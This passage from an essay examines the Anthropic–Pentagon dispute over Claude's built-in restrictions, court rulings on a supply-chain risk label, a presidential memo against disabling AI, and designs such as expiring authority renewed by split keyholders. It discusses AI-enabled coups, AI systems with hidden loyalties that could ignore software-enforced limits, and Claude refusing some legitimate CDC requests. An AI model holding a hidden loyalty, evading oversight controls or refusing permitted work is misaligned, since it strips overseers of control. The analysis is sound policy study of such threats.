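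If that account is right, the objection was serious. A crew with a minute to react cannot wait for a company to answer the phone, and a unit that has lost contact cannot call. The department also had a democratic argument, that the president and the officials he appoints should decide how the armed forces fight.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the department makes military decisions and said the company had never objected to a particular operation. He believed that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that the restrictions came from the company's knowledge of how its models fail. He offered to help the department move to another supplier. He also acknowledged that autonomous weapons might prove critical for national defence, so his objection was only to the current technology. The Congressional Research Service notes that the department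 is not publicly known to use any leading AI model in an autonomous weapon.

There was little evidence to support the fear of a shutdown in the middle of an operation. The department backed away from its claim that Anthropic had backdoor access and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. The narrower worry that a model will refuse some tasks is better supported, because a model can be trained to refuse them and will keep refusing wherever it runs. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, until Anthropic and its partners resolved the problem.

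Two courts reviewed the Pentagon's supply chain risk label for Anthropic under different laws and reached opposite results. In August Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism, though she added that the department was free to choose its AI supplier. In September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the label under the other law by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude to block tasks the department considered authorised, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority considered the company's good intentions irrelevant.

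Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not treat a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk, as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. Openness matters for any built-in limit because a commander can plan around a restriction he knows about, but a hidden one may catch him unprepared in battle.

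Anthropic has asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Former service secretaries and retired senior officers had earlier filed a brief supporting the company (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). On 18 November the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). The court's past record suggests that it will probably agree to a rehearing, according to Morse (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

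Neither ruling settles who should decide when AI may control weapons. Hegseth told the company that other suppliers had never raised its concerns. In January, he had ordered the department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract. If suppliers accept the clause, only the law and the department's own policies will still limit how it uses their AI. For autonomous weapons, many of the details are in the directive, which the department can rewrite and waive.

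### The clause against switching weapons off

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) made the Pentagon's position a general policy in June. It requires that no company or adversary be able to disable an AI system that American forces depend on, and it tells agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. Agency heads may grant a company an exception for up to a year, whereas a waiver for an autonomous weapon need not expire. They must report each exception to two of the president's assistants within 30 days.

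The Starlink case is the best argument for the clause, since a commander cannot plan an attack around a service that its owner may withhold. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* describes the policy as combining lucrative contracts with penalties written into them.

Critics worry about what would replace the suppliers' restraint. The memorandum forbids unlawful surveillance, but according to the Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026), it creates no dedicated body to enforce the ban and leaves that to commanders and agency heads. The American privacy group EPIC says the memorandum pays "lip service" to constitutional rights (*White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI*, 2026).

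The clause is also ambiguous. If "prevent use" covers only technical means, Claude already complied, because Anthropic had no way to switch it off. If it also covers contract terms, a supplier could not rule out any use by contract. Either way, the clause restricts companies and adversaries, so another part of the government could still hold a renewal key.

### AI forces loyal to one person

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, consider a commander who holds all three roles over a whole army. Today a leader who wants to seize power illegally needs the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who can refuse. In August 1991 Soviet special forces did not carry out a planned assault on the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days.

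They argue that AI could remove this obstacle in three ways. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that openly obey only him. Someone who builds AI systems could give them a hidden loyalty, which those systems might pass on to others they help to build. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it for planning, cyberattacks and weapons design.

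An expiry time with outside renewal would help most against open loyalty. Suppose a country's armed drones stop working every Sunday night unless a parliamentary committee renews their authority. If the president sends troops to close parliament on Monday, he can use the drones for almost a week. To keep using them after that, he has to persuade or coerce the committee's members, or find a way to replace their renewal key. Without the expiry time, his opponents would have to stop the drones by force.

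A one-week limit may be too long, since the 1991 coup was over in three days. A daily limit would leave a usurper less time, but it would give a foreign enemy seven chances a week instead of one to disarm the country by blocking a renewal. Members of the committee could also disarm an elected government during someone else's coup.

Outside renewal does less to prevent the other two dangers. An AI system with a hidden loyalty might ignore the expiry time if its own software enforced it, so the clock would have to be in separate hardware, such as the warhead's fuse. A group that used AI to plan a coup or break into government computers might not need any weapon with an expiry time.

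Davidson and his co-authors also want AI systems that refuse to help with coups, and audits that look for hidden loyalties. In the Anthropic case, however, the majority counted built-in refusals as a reason to fear a supplier. That fear has some basis, because a company that can train a model to refuse unlawful orders could also train it to refuse lawful ones. Audits by several independent parties would address both concerns. But no AI-assisted coup has happened, and the argument rests on how past coups succeeded and failed.

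### Splitting the roles

The simplest remedy is to require more than one person to renew the authority. A renewal message can carry a digital signature made with a secret key. The munition stores a matching public key, which can check signatures but cannot create them, so an enemy who captures one munition cannot forge renewals for others. The message must also name the munition and its new expiry time, or someone could reuse an old message.

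Suppose each keyholder can answer in time on 90 per cent of occasions and would wrongly approve 10 per cent of improper requests. If they act independently, the results are:

| Signatures needed | Proper renewals that succeed | Improper renewals that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| The only keyholder | 90% | 10% |
| Both of two | 81% | 1% |
| Any two of three | 97% | 3% |
| All three | 73% | 0.1% |

Requiring signatures from two of three keyholders is better than relying on one, because no single keyholder can approve the commander's request alone, and the other two can still sign if one is killed. The advantage shrinks if the commander appoints all three and can dismiss them, or if one missile can kill them all.

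Tamper evidence, such as a seal that breaks when somebody opens the casing, would reveal an attempt to replace the stored key or the clock. The US directive already requires appropriate protection against tampering, but the stated aim is to guard against interference by unauthorised parties. It also requires the heads of regional and other major commands to get senior approval before modifying a weapon for uses that require such approval. Neither rule restrains the officials who give the approvals, and a broken seal is useful only if someone outside their control inspects it.

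A log can record who set each limit, who extended it and when. If each entry includes a code calculated from the one before, changing an old entry means the later codes no longer match. Whoever keeps the log could still recalculate all the later codes, so an outsider needs a copy of the latest one to detect this. Logs would help with a question like the one about the March 2026 strikes on Oman, by showing whether a unit had been out of contact or had received an order. They cannot stop an attack, and they will not deter a leader who expects to control the courts.

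Outside approval can slow defence, as opponents object, but it need not delay each shot, because a renewal can cover a period. If the keyholders sign on Wednesday for the following week, a crew can fire immediately during that week. Approving each shot separately would take too long. The Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado in 2003 had about a minute to decide, too little time to collect two signatures from another institution. The delay matters more when a war begins without warning, and a law could let commanders act alone for the first few days.

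The danger to the keyholders is harder to remove. Strikes like those that killed Iran's leaders could leave a country's forces with nobody to renew their authority. Adding keyholders in more places would make this less likely, but it would also give an enemy more people to bribe or threaten.

The other objection is that outsiders would gain a veto. They would, because a limit binds the commander only if someone else can enforce it. It matters a lot who holds the veto, because a legislature answers to the same voters as the government, while a supplier may answer to foreign voters or to none.

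The harm a veto can do also depends on when it applies. Ukraine relies on drones for most of its strikes and faces an enemy that jams its links, so many people could die if a renewal arrived a day late. A country at peace that keeps thousands of autonomous weapons in storage would lose very little by requiring a second institution's key before anyone could switch them on.
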